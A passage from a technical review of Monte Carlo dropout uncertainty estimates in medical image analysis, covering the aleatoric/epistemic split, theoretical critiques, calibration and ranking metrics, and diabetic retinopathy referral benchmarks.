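*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) popularised the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the image, and more images of the same kind do not reduce it. If the edge of a tumour fades into swollen tissue, three experts may draw three different outlines, and even an excellent model's prediction should be uncertain there. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and enough data can remove it. A model trained on two examples of a rare tumour may give an uncertain prediction for the third, and two hundred more examples could fix that.

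To estimate the aleatoric part when predicting a quantity, they had the network output a noise variance s² next to each prediction, and trained it with this loss:

loss = error² ÷ (2s²) + ½ × log s²

A large s² shrinks the first term of the loss and enlarges the second. The loss is lowest when s² equals the network's typical squared error on such inputs, so the network learns to predict a high s² for the kinds of pixels it usually gets wrong. The epistemic part is the variance of the predictions across dropout passes. In classification, expected entropy measures the aleatoric part and mutual information measures the epistemic part.

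Kendall and Gal then checked whether the two parts behaved as defined. In one task, estimating distances from a single photograph, they increased the training set from a quarter of its 400 images to half and then to all of them. The epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. This is good evidence that dropout spread responds to the amount of data in a real imaging network. But they also found that models with only one of the two measures ranked pixels in almost the same way, whichever measure they used. They suggested that each kind of uncertainty partly makes up for the absence of the other.

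The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty has since become routine in medicine. *PULSE* (2026), a paper about medical image-to-image models, says that methods based on model disagreement, including dropout, mostly capture epistemic uncertainty. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) interprets both kinds for clinicians. It says that high aleatoric uncertainty should lead them to describe a wide range of possible outcomes, and that high epistemic uncertainty, computed from dropout passes, suggests that the training data included few similar patients. The second interpretation is a specific claim about a patient and could change what a doctor does next.

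Dropout uncertainty does not always reflect gaps in what the model has learned. Suppose a network has never learned to tell two tumour types apart, although a specialist can. It may output a probability of 0.5 on every dropout pass, in which case mutual information is zero and all of the uncertainty is classed as aleatoric. A clinician would then wrongly attribute the uncertainty to the scan rather than to the model.

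### More data, same spread

A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the dropout distribution need not narrow, because the dropout rate is fixed in advance and does not depend on the data. Osband had raised the problem in a 2016 note, and the 2018 paper corrects a derivation in that note but keeps its conclusion.

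Their minimal example is a network that estimates a single average. It adds up the values of d units, and dropout removes each unit with probability r. Training gives all the units the same value, and the passes then have:

standard deviation = mean × √(r ÷ (d × (1 − r)))

The formula does not include the number of measurements. Suppose ten units estimate the average diameter of a kind of lesion, and the measurements average 20 mm and vary individually by about 4 mm. Without weight decay, the spreads are as follows.

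| Measurements | Bayesian posterior (weak prior) | Dropout rate 0.1 | Dropout rate 0.2 | Dropout rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 mm | 2.1 mm | 3.1 mm | 5.7 mm |
| 1,000 | 0.13 mm | 2.1 mm | 3.1 mm | 5.7 mm |
| 100,000 | 0.013 mm | 2.1 mm | 3.1 mm | 5.7 mm |

For a given dropout rate and number of units, the values in the dropout columns depend only on the average of the measurements. The spread is proportional to that average, so lesions averaging 10 mm would get half the spread of lesions averaging 20 mm, even if the measurements were equally good.

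Osband and colleagues also proved that, for any network, duplicating every training example leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. As they acknowledge, this result is somewhat contrived, since a second copy of a scan contains no new information. In their more telling experiment with a small two-layer network, the dropout spread did not narrow as they added data, while the spread of networks trained on resampled data did. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) likewise found that neither the amount of training data nor its variance affected the estimate. It also found the same scaling with the size of the output, most visibly when dropout is just before the last layer.

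Gal has accepted part of this. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, describe a fixed dropout rate as a degeneracy in how the model represents uncertainty, and say that the rate has to fall towards zero as data accumulate. They propose learning the rate during training. On artificial data, the learned rates were near 0.5 with 10 examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty also shrank. Most of the medical networks described so far use a fixed rate.

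In Kendall and Gal's experiment, the spread fell even though the dropout rate stayed at 0.2, probably because the network could learn more from new images. The loss penalises passes that disagree with the label, so with more varied examples the network can learn features that several units share, and removing one unit then affects the prediction less. In Osband's example, by contrast, the network has nothing left to learn once it has learned the average. Dropout spread can therefore fall as a network improves, but nothing makes it fall at the rate a posterior's spread would, and part of it may never go away.

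A larger medical experiment fits this. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, trained ten chest X-ray classifiers on between 138 and 137,593 images and ran them with a dropout rate of 0.1. More data lowered the average spread at every stage of training. But the spread also rose late in each training run, as the network began to overfit, even though the data had not changed. Hauke and colleagues take this as a sign that the spread tracks how well the model generalises. A simpler explanation may be that weights tend to grow during long training, and Gal and colleagues point out that larger weights increase the spread when the dropout rate is fixed.

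### A finite set of networks

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) criticize the approximate posterior itself. Dropout either keeps each weight at its fitted value or sets it to zero, so the approximate posterior puts all its probability on a finite set of networks and none on the networks in between.

They showed this on a problem small enough to list every network. The true curve was a sum of ten bumps at fixed positions with random heights, and the model had the same ten bumps, so it could in principle match the curve exactly. The model had ten weights to fit to noisy points, and dropout can keep or delete each one, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible networks. None of them matched the true curve, so the method assigned it a probability of zero. The exact posterior for this problem is a bell-shaped distribution with a known formula, and its KL divergence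 from the dropout version was infinite. For the bell-shaped approximations they tried, the divergence was between 0.8 and 4.2.

The zero probability is less serious than it sounds, because any finite set of networks has the same defect, including a deep ensemble of five, and a set can miss the exact truth while still containing curves very near it. The location of the 1,024 curves is a bigger problem. Each one is the fitted curve with some bumps missing, so the passes spread out most where the fitted bumps are tall, regardless of how many data points are there. As Le Folgoc and colleagues put it, the location of the curves is an artefact of the method, unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

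Dropout can also be seen as changing the original model rather than approximating its posterior. It adds the assumption that each weight has some chance of being zero, and never updates that chance in light of the data. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) made a related criticism in *Variational Bayesian dropout: pitfalls and fixes*. The approximate posterior is singular, meaning that it concentrates its probability on isolated points or thin slices, so the ordinary KL divergence cannot be used. They proposed a modified version to replace it.

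### A gap in the training data

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether the spread of predictions widens where the model has no data, which is the property that matters most for safety. They generated points from a wavy curve, left out the middle stretch, and fitted three models to 15, 50 or 150 points. The first two were standard Bayesian methods. One was a Gaussian process, which puts probabilities directly on curves, and the other was a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled with a procedure much slower and more faithful than MC dropout. The third model was a network with two layers of 32 units and MC dropout at a rate of 0.15.

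The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network gave narrow bands near the data and wide ones across the gap and beyond the ends. The dropout band had roughly the same width everywhere. Adding noise to the data widened it by about the same amount inside the gap as outside. In a two-dimensional version with a round hole in the training data, the dropout spread was again constant over the whole area, although the errors in the hole were large.

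Dropout can produce a band of similar width in the gap and near the data because the units that carry the curve across the gap are largely the ones that fit the data on either side, so deleting a few of them moves the curve about as much in both places. Separately trained networks behave differently because each learns its own curve across the gap. When Djupskås and colleagues pooled dropout networks trained from several random seeds, the band widened in the gap much as it did for the Bayesian methods. The match was closer still when they trained the pooled networks without dropout, which suggests that the improvement came from training several networks and that the masks contributed little.

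### From toy curves to 3D scans

With a dropout rate of 0.15, a network with 32 units per layer loses about five units per layer in each pass, while a segmentation network has millions of weights and much redundancy. Width may matter. The carbon dioxide networks, whose spread did grow beyond the data, had 1,024 units per layer. The input in these tests is one or two numbers, so a gap has clear edges. A scan has millions of voxels and no new patient exactly matches an old one, so it is hard to say what counts as a gap. The toy networks also predict quantities that can take any value, whereas a diagnosis or an outline comes from probabilities between 0 and 1, which compress the spread near both ends.

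A hospital can't use the toy results to predict how badly dropout will do on its MRI scans, and Djupskås and colleagues say that more experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method. But the results do remove the theoretical guarantee. Researchers can compare dropout with a posterior they know to be right only on toy problems, and it did not match there, so nobody can assume from the mathematics alone that it matches in a network too large to check.

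Evidence from real images is also mixed. Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *ValUES*, tested whether the measures separate the two kinds of uncertainty, first on artificial 3D shapes with blurred edges and then on CT scans of lung nodules that four radiologists had outlined. An aleatoric measure should be high where the radiologists disagree, and an epistemic measure should be high for types of nodule that were missing from training. Neither should detect what the other does. The measures separated the two kinds of uncertainty on the artificial shapes but did not reliably do so on real data. *ValUES* also criticises Kendall and Gal's evidence on unfamiliar images because it compares average scores between datasets. Averages can differ even when the scores of individual images overlap too much to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

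*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which covers pulse signals, warns that the usual ways of separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty produce significantly correlated estimates. Some correlation is natural, since noisy examples are often also rare, but if it is strong, there is little reason to show a clinician both numbers. The epistemic estimate also depends on the method. In *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound using Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025), the average mutual information was 0.002 with MC dropout and 0.013 with a deep ensemble, and both figures are labeled "epistemic uncertainty".

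### Useful without being Bayesian

A score can flag likely errors without being a posterior, as long as it tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Its scale can be arbitrary and the theory behind it mistaken. The objections above therefore differ in how much they matter to a hospital. The zero probability in Le Folgoc's example does not directly change how cases are ranked, and neither does a spread that is too wide by the same factor for every patient. The flat band across the gap is much more serious because it led to silent failures, where the errors were large but the score was no higher than elsewhere.

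Hauke and colleagues tested how much dropout passes helped to identify wrong predictions on chest X-rays. Ranking predictions by how close an ordinary run's score came to 0.5 separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.74. Adding the dropout spread raised this to 0.77. The gain is statistically reliable, so the passes add some information about errors, but the ordinary run alone provided most of the ability to find them. All the images came from one hospital, and the experiment cannot show whether the spread is truly epistemic.

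Kahl and colleagues argue that uncertainty estimates should be tested on the task they are meant for. The tasks they list include finding failed outlines, spotting unfamiliar images, choosing which scans an expert should label next, and showing where experts would disagree. A score that does well at one may do badly at another, so a good result on finding failed outlines doesn't justify using the score to flag unfamiliar patients.

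### Putting "epistemic" on a clinical display

Even a correct measure of epistemic uncertainty would not necessarily show whether more training data would help, as many users assume. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. One is the mutual information, and the other is the part of the uncertainty that more training data would remove. In Young's example, all the training data come from one of two locations. The labels there are coin flips, while the label at the other location depends on a hidden bit that the coin flips don't reveal. Mutual information at the second location stays at its maximum however much data arrives from the first, but a single example from the second removes it completely. A hospital that trains a model only on adults may be in a similar position with children, since ten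 thousand more adult scans might not help them at all while a few hundred children's scans might help a lot. Kendall and Gal's figures may show the same effect. For a network trained on street scenes and tested on indoor photographs, the epistemic measure was 10.9 with a quarter of the street data and 11.8 with all of it.

Replacing dropout with an ensemble would not justify the label "epistemic uncertainty", since Young also proved that ensemble disagreement can depend on the details of training and entirely fail to reflect what the model does not know.

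A display can accurately describe the score as variation in the model's answer between runs, because that is what the score measures. A supplier can test the further claim that a high score means the model has seen few similar patients. It could leave a known group of patients out of training and check that the score distinguishes them from familiar patients whose scans are merely blurry. It could then retrain the model with the group included and check that their scores fall. The equivalent test for aleatoric uncertainty needs scans that several experts have outlined independently, so that the uncertainty map can be compared with the places where the experts disagreed.

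## How can one tell whether an uncertainty estimate is any good?

A hospital can use an uncertainty score without knowing whether it is truly epistemic, as long as someone has shown that it works. Researchers test this on scans with known correct answers and look for two properties. A score ranks well if wrong predictions get higher uncertainty than right ones. It is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies.

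A model can be well calibrated without ranking its answers well, or the reverse. The model in the first section that scored all 1,000 scans at 0.97 was perfectly calibrated, but its scores did not rank the scans at all. Suppose instead that a model gives 0.75 to each of the 900 scans it gets right and 0.65 to each of the 100 it gets wrong. A threshold of 0.70 separates all the errors from the correct answers, so the ranking is perfect. But the probabilities are badly off, because a doctor would expect about two in three of the answers scored 0.65 to be right, when all of them are wrong.

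Whether ranking or calibration matters depends on how the estimate is used. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that ranking is enough whenever the score only separates more confident cases from less confident ones, as when software flags scans. Calibration matters when a person reads the number itself, for example to weigh a 70% chance of cancer against the risks of a biopsy.

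### Measuring ranking

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC for error detection. It is the AUC of the earlier sections, applied to the model's mistakes. Pick one wrong and one right prediction at random, and the AUROC is the chance that the wrong one has the higher uncertainty:

AUROC = (pairs in which the wrong prediction is more uncertain + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (wrong predictions × right predictions)

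AUROC is 1 when every error has a higher uncertainty score than every correct prediction, and 0.5 when the scores are random. Only the order of the scores counts, so AUROC works for variance, entropy or any other measure. It doesn't show how many errors a model makes, so a model with 10 errors and a model with 300 can both have an AUROC of 0.90.

### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 or 20 of equal width. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of predictions that were right. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

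ECE = sum over bins of (predictions in the bin ÷ all predictions) × |average confidence − share right|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 predictions.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 700 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.049 |

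The ECE is 0.084, and the model is overconfident in every bin. Of the two models above, the one that always output 0.97 has an ECE of 0, and the one that separated its errors perfectly has an ECE of 0.29.

ECE requires probabilities, so with MC dropout researchers can calculate it for the softmax score averaged over the passes but not for mutual information. A mutual information of 0.3 bits is not a prediction of how often the model is right, so it cannot be checked against observed accuracy.

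### The risk-coverage curve

AUROC and ECE leave out what a hospital most wants to know, which is how many errors get through for a given amount of checking. Two quantities describe this for any threshold τ on the confidence score:

coverage = cases with confidence of at least τ ÷ all cases

selective risk = total error of those cases ÷ number of those cases

In the first section's example, 200 of 1,000 scans were flagged, so coverage was 80%. Selective risk was 2.5% (20 ÷ 800) when the flagged scans contained 60 of the 80 errors, and 6.3% (50 ÷ 800) when they contained 30. With no flags, it would have been 8%.

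Moving the threshold from strict to lenient traces the risk-coverage curve. The area under it, called AURC, is the average selective risk along the way. *ShiftGuard* (2026) calculates it by accepting cases one at a time, most confident first:

AURC = (1/N) × sum over k from 1 to N of (average error of the k most confident cases)

A lower AURC is better. The error can be 0 or 1, as in a diagnosis, or a matter of degree. For outlines, Zenk and colleagues use 1 minus the Dice score. They show what AURC can detect with an example of four outlines, here called A, B, C and D, which have errors of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72.

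| Order, most confident first | Selective risk after 1, 2, 3 and 4 cases | AURC | Rank correlation of uncertainty with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (perfect) | 0.100, 0.300, 0.433, 0.505 | 0.335 | 1.0 |
| B, A, C, D | 0.500, 0.300, 0.433, 0.505 | 0.435 | 0.8 |
| A, B, D, C | 0.100, 0.300, 0.440, 0.505 | 0.336 | 0.8 |

Rank correlation treats both swaps alike because each exchanges two neighbours, but their effects on patients are very different. Suppose the hospital accepts only the most confident outline and reviews the rest. Swapping A and B makes it accept an outline with a Dice score of 0.5 and send a good one for review. Swapping C and D changes nothing, since both are poor and go for review anyway. The problem is worse in a realistic test set, where most outlines are good and similar and a few are bad, because rank correlation then depends mostly on the order of the good outlines,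 which hardly matters.

Randomly ordered confidence scores would give an AURC of 0.505 on average here, equal to the average error. The formula for AURC also differs between papers. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) joins the points of the risk-coverage curve with straight lines and divides the area by the curve's width, which would give 0.345 for the perfect order instead of 0.335. AURC values are therefore comparable only within a study or between studies that use the same formula.

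Albzour and Lam also show that ranking can improve while calibration worsens on real images. They classified 917 single cells from Pap smears as normal or abnormal, and compared one network with the average of two. Averaging halved the AURC, from 0.0045 to 0.0022, but raised the ECE from 0.025 to 0.034. They explain that averaging pulls probabilities towards the middle, which hurts calibration, and makes either network's mistakes less confident, which helps ranking. When the most confident cells were accepted first, the single network made its first error at 18% coverage and the pair at 73%. These two figures are fragile, because each depends on the position of a single error.

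The pair made fewer errors in total than the single network, but it missed 14 abnormal cells where the single network missed 10. AURC as calculated in that study counts a missed abnormality and a false alarm equally, although in screening a missed abnormality is much worse.

### What a single area can hide

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) criticises AURC for giving too much weight to the most confident errors. Its co-authors include Jaeger, who had recommended AURC two years earlier. The most confident case is included in every selective risk along the curve, and the first of these risks are calculated from only a few cases, so a single error raises them sharply. With 1,000 cases, an error on the most confident case adds about 11 times as much to the AURC as an error on the 500th most confident.

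Their alternative, AUGRC, divides by all the cases instead of only the accepted ones, so it averages the share of all cases that are both wrong and unflagged. By this measure, the error in first place counts only twice as much as the one in 500th. For right-or-wrong predictions it reduces to a formula in the accuracy a and the AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

For the four outlines, AUGRC is 0.251 in the perfect order, 0.276 with A and B swapped, and 0.253 with C and D swapped, so the harmful swap still raises it far more than the harmless one.

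The choice of metric can change which method looks best. On a standard set of everyday photographs, MC dropout's predictive entropy had a better AURC than a method that was more accurate and ranked its errors better. The more accurate method scored worse because of a few very confident errors among its 446, on photographs that were ambiguous or had the wrong label. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets. A heavy penalty for confident errors is defensible because these are the silent failures, but its size should reflect the harm to patients, and in AURC it depends only on how the metric is calculated.

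A hospital also uses only one threshold. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) warns that a method can have a good area under the curve because it does well at 50% to 70% coverage, yet miss more dangerous cases than another method at 80%, as happened in its MC dropout experiment. Also reporting the selective risk at a few fixed coverages, as *ShiftGuard* does at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, shows where the methods' ranking changes.

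### Four requirements for a fair test

Zenk and colleagues set four requirements for testing how well a method detects failed outlines, and adapted two of them from Jaeger and colleagues.

An uncertainty score meant to flag errors should be tested on how well it flags them. Researchers often test something related instead, such as whether the score picks out unfamiliar images. But a model may outline most scans from a new hospital well, even though all of them are unfamiliar, and it can fail on a familiar scan. Others test how closely the uncertainty score predicts the Dice score. This excludes scores on any other scale, although flagging only needs a score that rises with the error.

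An evaluation of uncertainty should count the model's accuracy as well as how well the uncertainty ranks its errors. Adding dropout can make a network less accurate while its AUROC improves. If a network makes 50 errors in 1,000 scans with an AUROC of 0.80, and dropout adds 50 more errors, all with very high uncertainty, the AUROC rises to about 0.90 even though the errors have doubled. AUGRC correctly gets worse, from 0.011 to 0.014. Average precision, a common alternative to AUROC, has a similar flaw. Jaeger and colleagues note that, with errors as the target, it is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier makes the most mistakes.

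*A measure should allow flexible definitions of error.* AUROC needs a cut-off between success and failure, and the result can depend on where researchers put it. If failure means a Dice score below 0.4, only C and D fail, and AUROC is a perfect 1.0 for all three orders in the table. If the cut-off is 0.6, B also fails, and swapping A and B lowers the AUROC to 0.67. Measures that accept a continuous error avoid this problem.

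For realistic failures, test sets should include scans from other scanners and patient groups, since hospitals will meet these. Some researchers use software to corrupt good outlines to get more failures. But the model did not produce those outlines, so researchers cannot use them to test methods that rely on its own passes or ensemble members, and most of these failures may be ones that would never happen.

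Zenk and colleagues compared AURC with AUROC, two correlation coefficients and the average error in predicting Dice. Only AURC met the first three requirements. Meeting the fourth depends on the choice of test scans.

### Background voxels and small tumours

In segmentation, the ECE can be low even when the network is badly calibrated on the difficult voxels, because most voxels in a scan are easy. In the brain scans that Wong and colleagues used, the network gave 98.5% of voxels a tumour probability below 0.05. If those voxels are perfectly calibrated and the remaining 1.5% are off by 0.40 on average, the ECE is only 0.006. *Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision* (Alsaid, Shrestha and Abbas, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.020 over whole images and 0.169 in the lesions for the same network.

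In *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, Barfoot, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues (2025) recommend the average calibration error, which gives every confidence bin the same weight so that the many confident background voxels don't outweigh the few uncertain ones at a tumour's edge. Pooling patients can also hide errors, because overconfidence in one patient cancels underconfidence in another. On brain tumours, their baseline network's calibration error was 0.060 when they pooled the voxels of all 200 test patients, and 0.146 when they scored each patient separately and averaged.

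Another remedy is to leave out the background. *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net* (2026) does this by measuring calibration only inside a region of interest. The choice of region needs care. Wong and colleagues kept every voxel that was truly tumour or had a predicted probability above 0.1, so every voxel they kept with a probability below 0.1 is tumour, and the network is bound to look wrong there.

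Easy background also inflates AUROC. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 voxels around a tumour are misclassified, and the uncertainty map separates them from the rest with an AUROC of 0.75. Including 900,000 voxels of distant background, all correctly classified and with zero uncertainty, raises the AUROC to 0.98, but the map is no more useful to someone correcting the outline.

A network can therefore have a very high voxel AUROC and still fail dangerously. Wong and colleagues' two networks had almost the same AUROC, 0.977 and 0.975, but the second was badly overconfident about the enhancing tumour, the small part that takes up contrast dye. Doctors use this part to judge treatment and to aim biopsies. About 40% of the voxels were truly enhancing tumour whether the network's probability was 0.1 or 0.9, and its uncertainty there was as low for patients with a Dice error above 0.4 as for patients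 with good outlines. The same network was the best calibrated of all for the tumour as a whole. Wong and colleagues also give an ECE of 0.915 for the enhancing tumour, but if the true frequency is about 40% at every probability, the gap between the two can't exceed about 0.60. The reported ECE is therefore hard to reconcile with the flat calibration curve, which is the safer evidence.

Most measures also ignore where the uncertainty is. Zeevi, Lieffrig and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially-Aware Evaluation of Segmentation Uncertainty*, show two maps with identical scores, one with uncertainty scattered all over the image and the other with uncertainty along the organ's edge, where a clinician would expect it. They propose three measures that take location into account:

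- Boundary uncertainty concentration is the average uncertainty near the predicted edge, divided by the sum of that average and the average elsewhere.
- Boundary-aware ECE compares uncertainty with error in bands at increasing distance from the true edge, and gives the nearest bands the most weight.
- The spatially-aware calibration error blurs the uncertainty map and the map of actual errors, then averages the difference between them.

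They tested the measures on prostate MRI with 30 dropout passes. For each scan they made a diffuse uncertainty map, using a high fixed dropout rate, and a sharper one, using rates adapted to the network. The sharper map scored better in 90% to 96% of comparisons on the three new measures, against 83% on ordinary ECE and 73% on AUROC. The test is partly circular, because the team had decided beforehand that uncertainty at the edge was better, and boundary concentration measures that. Boundary concentration could also mislead. If the network misses a second tumour but is rightly uncertain about that area, the uncertainty lies far from the predicted edge and worsens the score. The blurred comparison is more convincing because it uses the actual errors.

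### When the experts disagree

Every measure in this section needs a correct answer for comparison, and for outlines that answer is one or more people's opinion. In *When Experts Disagree* (2025), two annotators traced blood vessels in X-ray images of the brain, and their tracings differed significantly. BraTS, the public brain tumour collection behind Wong's and Barfoot's results, combines several experts' outlines into one reference. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) says such labels are better understood as approximations.

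Disagreement between experts limits how low a measured error can go. If two experts' outlines of a tumour overlap with a Dice score of 0.85, a model that copies one of them exactly still has an error of 0.15 against the other. Flagging more cases can't remove that part of the selective risk. For this reason, *MS-DKC* (2026) recommends interpreting a model's performance relative to the variation between experts. A failure cut-off also makes little sense unless that variation is known.

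Disagreement between experts also distorts calibration. Suppose two of three experts mark a voxel as tumour and the model gives it a probability of 0.67. The fused reference labels the voxel as tumour, so across many such voxels the model looks underconfident by 0.33, even though its probability matches the share of experts who marked tumour. In *TwinTrack*, Kirscher and Ertl (2026) treat disagreement over pancreatic tumours as real uncertainty and adjust the model's probabilities to match the share of experts who mark each voxel. This requires scans with several expert outlines each, which are expensive. CURVAS, a competition for software that outlines abdominal organs, provides three outlines per CT scan.

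It takes less work to have another expert re-read the model's most confident errors. There are usually few of them, they raise the AURC the most, and some will turn out to be faulty labels rather than silent failures. But re-reading only errors can only make the model look better, so the expert also needs to re-read some confident predictions that agreed with the reference, since the model and the first annotator may have made the same mistake.

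## Does dropout uncertainty catch wrong diagnoses?

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) brought MC dropout into diagnosis with *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*. They used photographs of the retina to study whether the method could identify which of a network's answers about diabetic eye disease were unreliable. Eye screening was a natural place to try this because the number of people with diabetes is rising and there are too few specialists to read all the photographs.

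The 35,126 training photographs and 53,576 test photographs came from a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Each had a clinician's grade from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage), and about 73% had grade 0. Leibig and colleagues trained one network to detect any disease and another to detect moderate disease or worse, the stage that British screening treats as sight-threatening. Both networks used dropout at a rate of 0.2 after every convolution. The uncertainty was the standard deviation of a network's outputs across the passes.

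On the any-disease question, the network was right on about 87% of the test photographs. Setting aside the 20% with the highest uncertainty raised this to about 90% on the rest, whereas setting aside a random 20% made no difference. The uncertain fifth therefore held a little under 40% of the errors, about twice what chance would give, leaving some 60% of the wrong diagnoses among photographs that nobody would check. In the first section's invented example, where clinicians stop looking at unflagged scans, the flags made patients safer only if the flagged fifth held at least 56% of the errors.

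Leibig and colleagues also compared their networks with British screening standards, which set a minimum sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes that a test catches) and specificity (the share of healthy eyes that it clears). The National Health Service requires 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. An older British Diabetic Association recommendation was 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. On Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 photographs, the networks met both standards without referring anyone. On the Kaggle photographs, they had to refer up to 30% of cases to meet the standards, depending on the standard, the diagnostic question and the network. For moderate disease, referring the most uncertain 30% of the Kaggle cases to a specialist raised the AUC from 0.927 to 0.956.

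The uncertain photographs were mostly ones that a clinician might also hesitate over. Grades on either side of the dividing line dominated the most uncertain group, which meant grades 0 and 1 for detecting any disease and grades 1 and 2 for detecting moderate disease. Patients with one healthy and one diseased eye also supplied nearly 20% of the photographs referred at a standard-deviation cut-off of 0.2 but only about 8% of the others, although the network processed one eye at a time.

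Leibig and colleagues then ranked the same photographs by the softmax score from an ordinary run, treating scores near 0.5 as uncertain. This did worse than dropout. On the any-disease question, it also did worse than random referral at referral rates up to about 30%. They concluded that a Bayesian method was necessary. If that were true of diagnostic networks in general, the extra passes would be well worth the computing time.

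### Two larger comparisons on the same disease

Yarin Gal, who co-invented MC dropout, took part in both follow-up benchmarks. For the first, *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019), Filos, Farquhar and colleagues trained nine networks for each method on the Kaggle photographs. Their comparison of dropout with softmax was unusually clean because both used the same trained networks, with dropout off for softmax and with 100 passes averaged with dropout on for MC dropout.

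Without referral, every method classified 84% to 85% of the test photographs correctly. A program that always answered "healthy" would score 81%, because only 19% of the eyes had moderate disease or worse. When each method referred the half of the photographs it was least certain about, accuracy on the other half was 86.1% for softmax, 89.9% for a deep ensemble and 91.3% for MC dropout. An ensemble of MC dropout networks reached 92.4%.

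*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with a network about ten times as large and only five passes per network. Every method improved, softmax the most. After referral of the most uncertain half of the photographs, softmax was right on 95.9% of the rest, the ensemble on 97.2% and MC dropout on 97.4%.

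We can calculate from the published accuracies what share of each method's errors fell in the half it referred, and use these shares to compare how well the methods ranked their errors. A random half would contain 50% of the errors on average. Both teams also tested on photographs from India, taken with different cameras.

| Share of errors in the most uncertain half | Filos, US test photographs | Filos, Indian photographs | Band, US test photographs | Band, Indian photographs |
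|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 56% | 52% | 82% | 55% |
| MC dropout | 72% | 63% | 86% | 55% |
| Deep ensemble | 67% | 63% | 86% | 70% |
| Ensemble of MC dropout networks | 74% | 69% | 87% | 52% |

On the US photographs, the advantage of MC dropout over softmax shrank from 16 percentage points in the first benchmark to 4 in the second. The softmax scores of the earlier, smaller network ranked errors hardly better than chance, so they were easy to beat. Even the 4-point advantage may overstate the benefit of MC dropout. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, point out that Band's softmax figures came from networks trained without any dropout. Part of the difference could therefore come from better training rather than the repeated passes.

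Two benchmarks tested an ensemble of dropout networks on photographs from the same Indian collection. The ensemble was the best method in one and no better than chance in the other. Network size and training seem to matter at least as much as the choice of uncertainty method.

Band and colleagues also found that referral lowered MC dropout's AUC on the Indian photographs. Without referral, the AUC was higher on these photographs (94.0%) than on the US ones (91.4%), so a hospital that looked only at those figures would have thought the model worked well on both. But the AUC on the Indian photographs fell to 87.4% when the most uncertain half of the patients went to an expert, and to 65.3% when 70% did. Accuracy on the remaining photographs rose only slightly, from 86.8% to 88.2%.

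Accuracy can hold steady while the AUC collapses, as an invented example shows. Suppose 900 photographs remain after referral, 750 of healthy eyes and 150 of diseased ones. The network gives scores close to 0 to all the healthy eyes and to 105 of the diseased ones. It classifies 795 of the 900 correctly, or 88%. But the 105 missed eyes score about the same as the healthy ones, so a randomly chosen diseased eye outranks a healthy one only about 65% of the time. In this mix, the network would miss 70% of the diseased eyes that were not referred, and all of these misses would be silent failures. The real mix may have been different, but a fall in AUC at steady accuracy is a reason to worry about leaving the confident cases unchecked.

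Referral did work on the Indian photographs for mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight its own bell curve. The half of the photographs that the method referred contained about 75% of its errors. It was one of the weakest methods in the benchmark, and on US photographs its accuracy was 85.7%, against 88.6% for plain softmax.

In another of Band's tests, MC dropout did much better than softmax. The team trained networks on eyes with at most moderate disease, then showed them 3,524 photographs of severe disease. MC dropout had to refer about half of the photographs to reach 100% accuracy on the rest, and softmax had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more.

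### One network, scored in several ways

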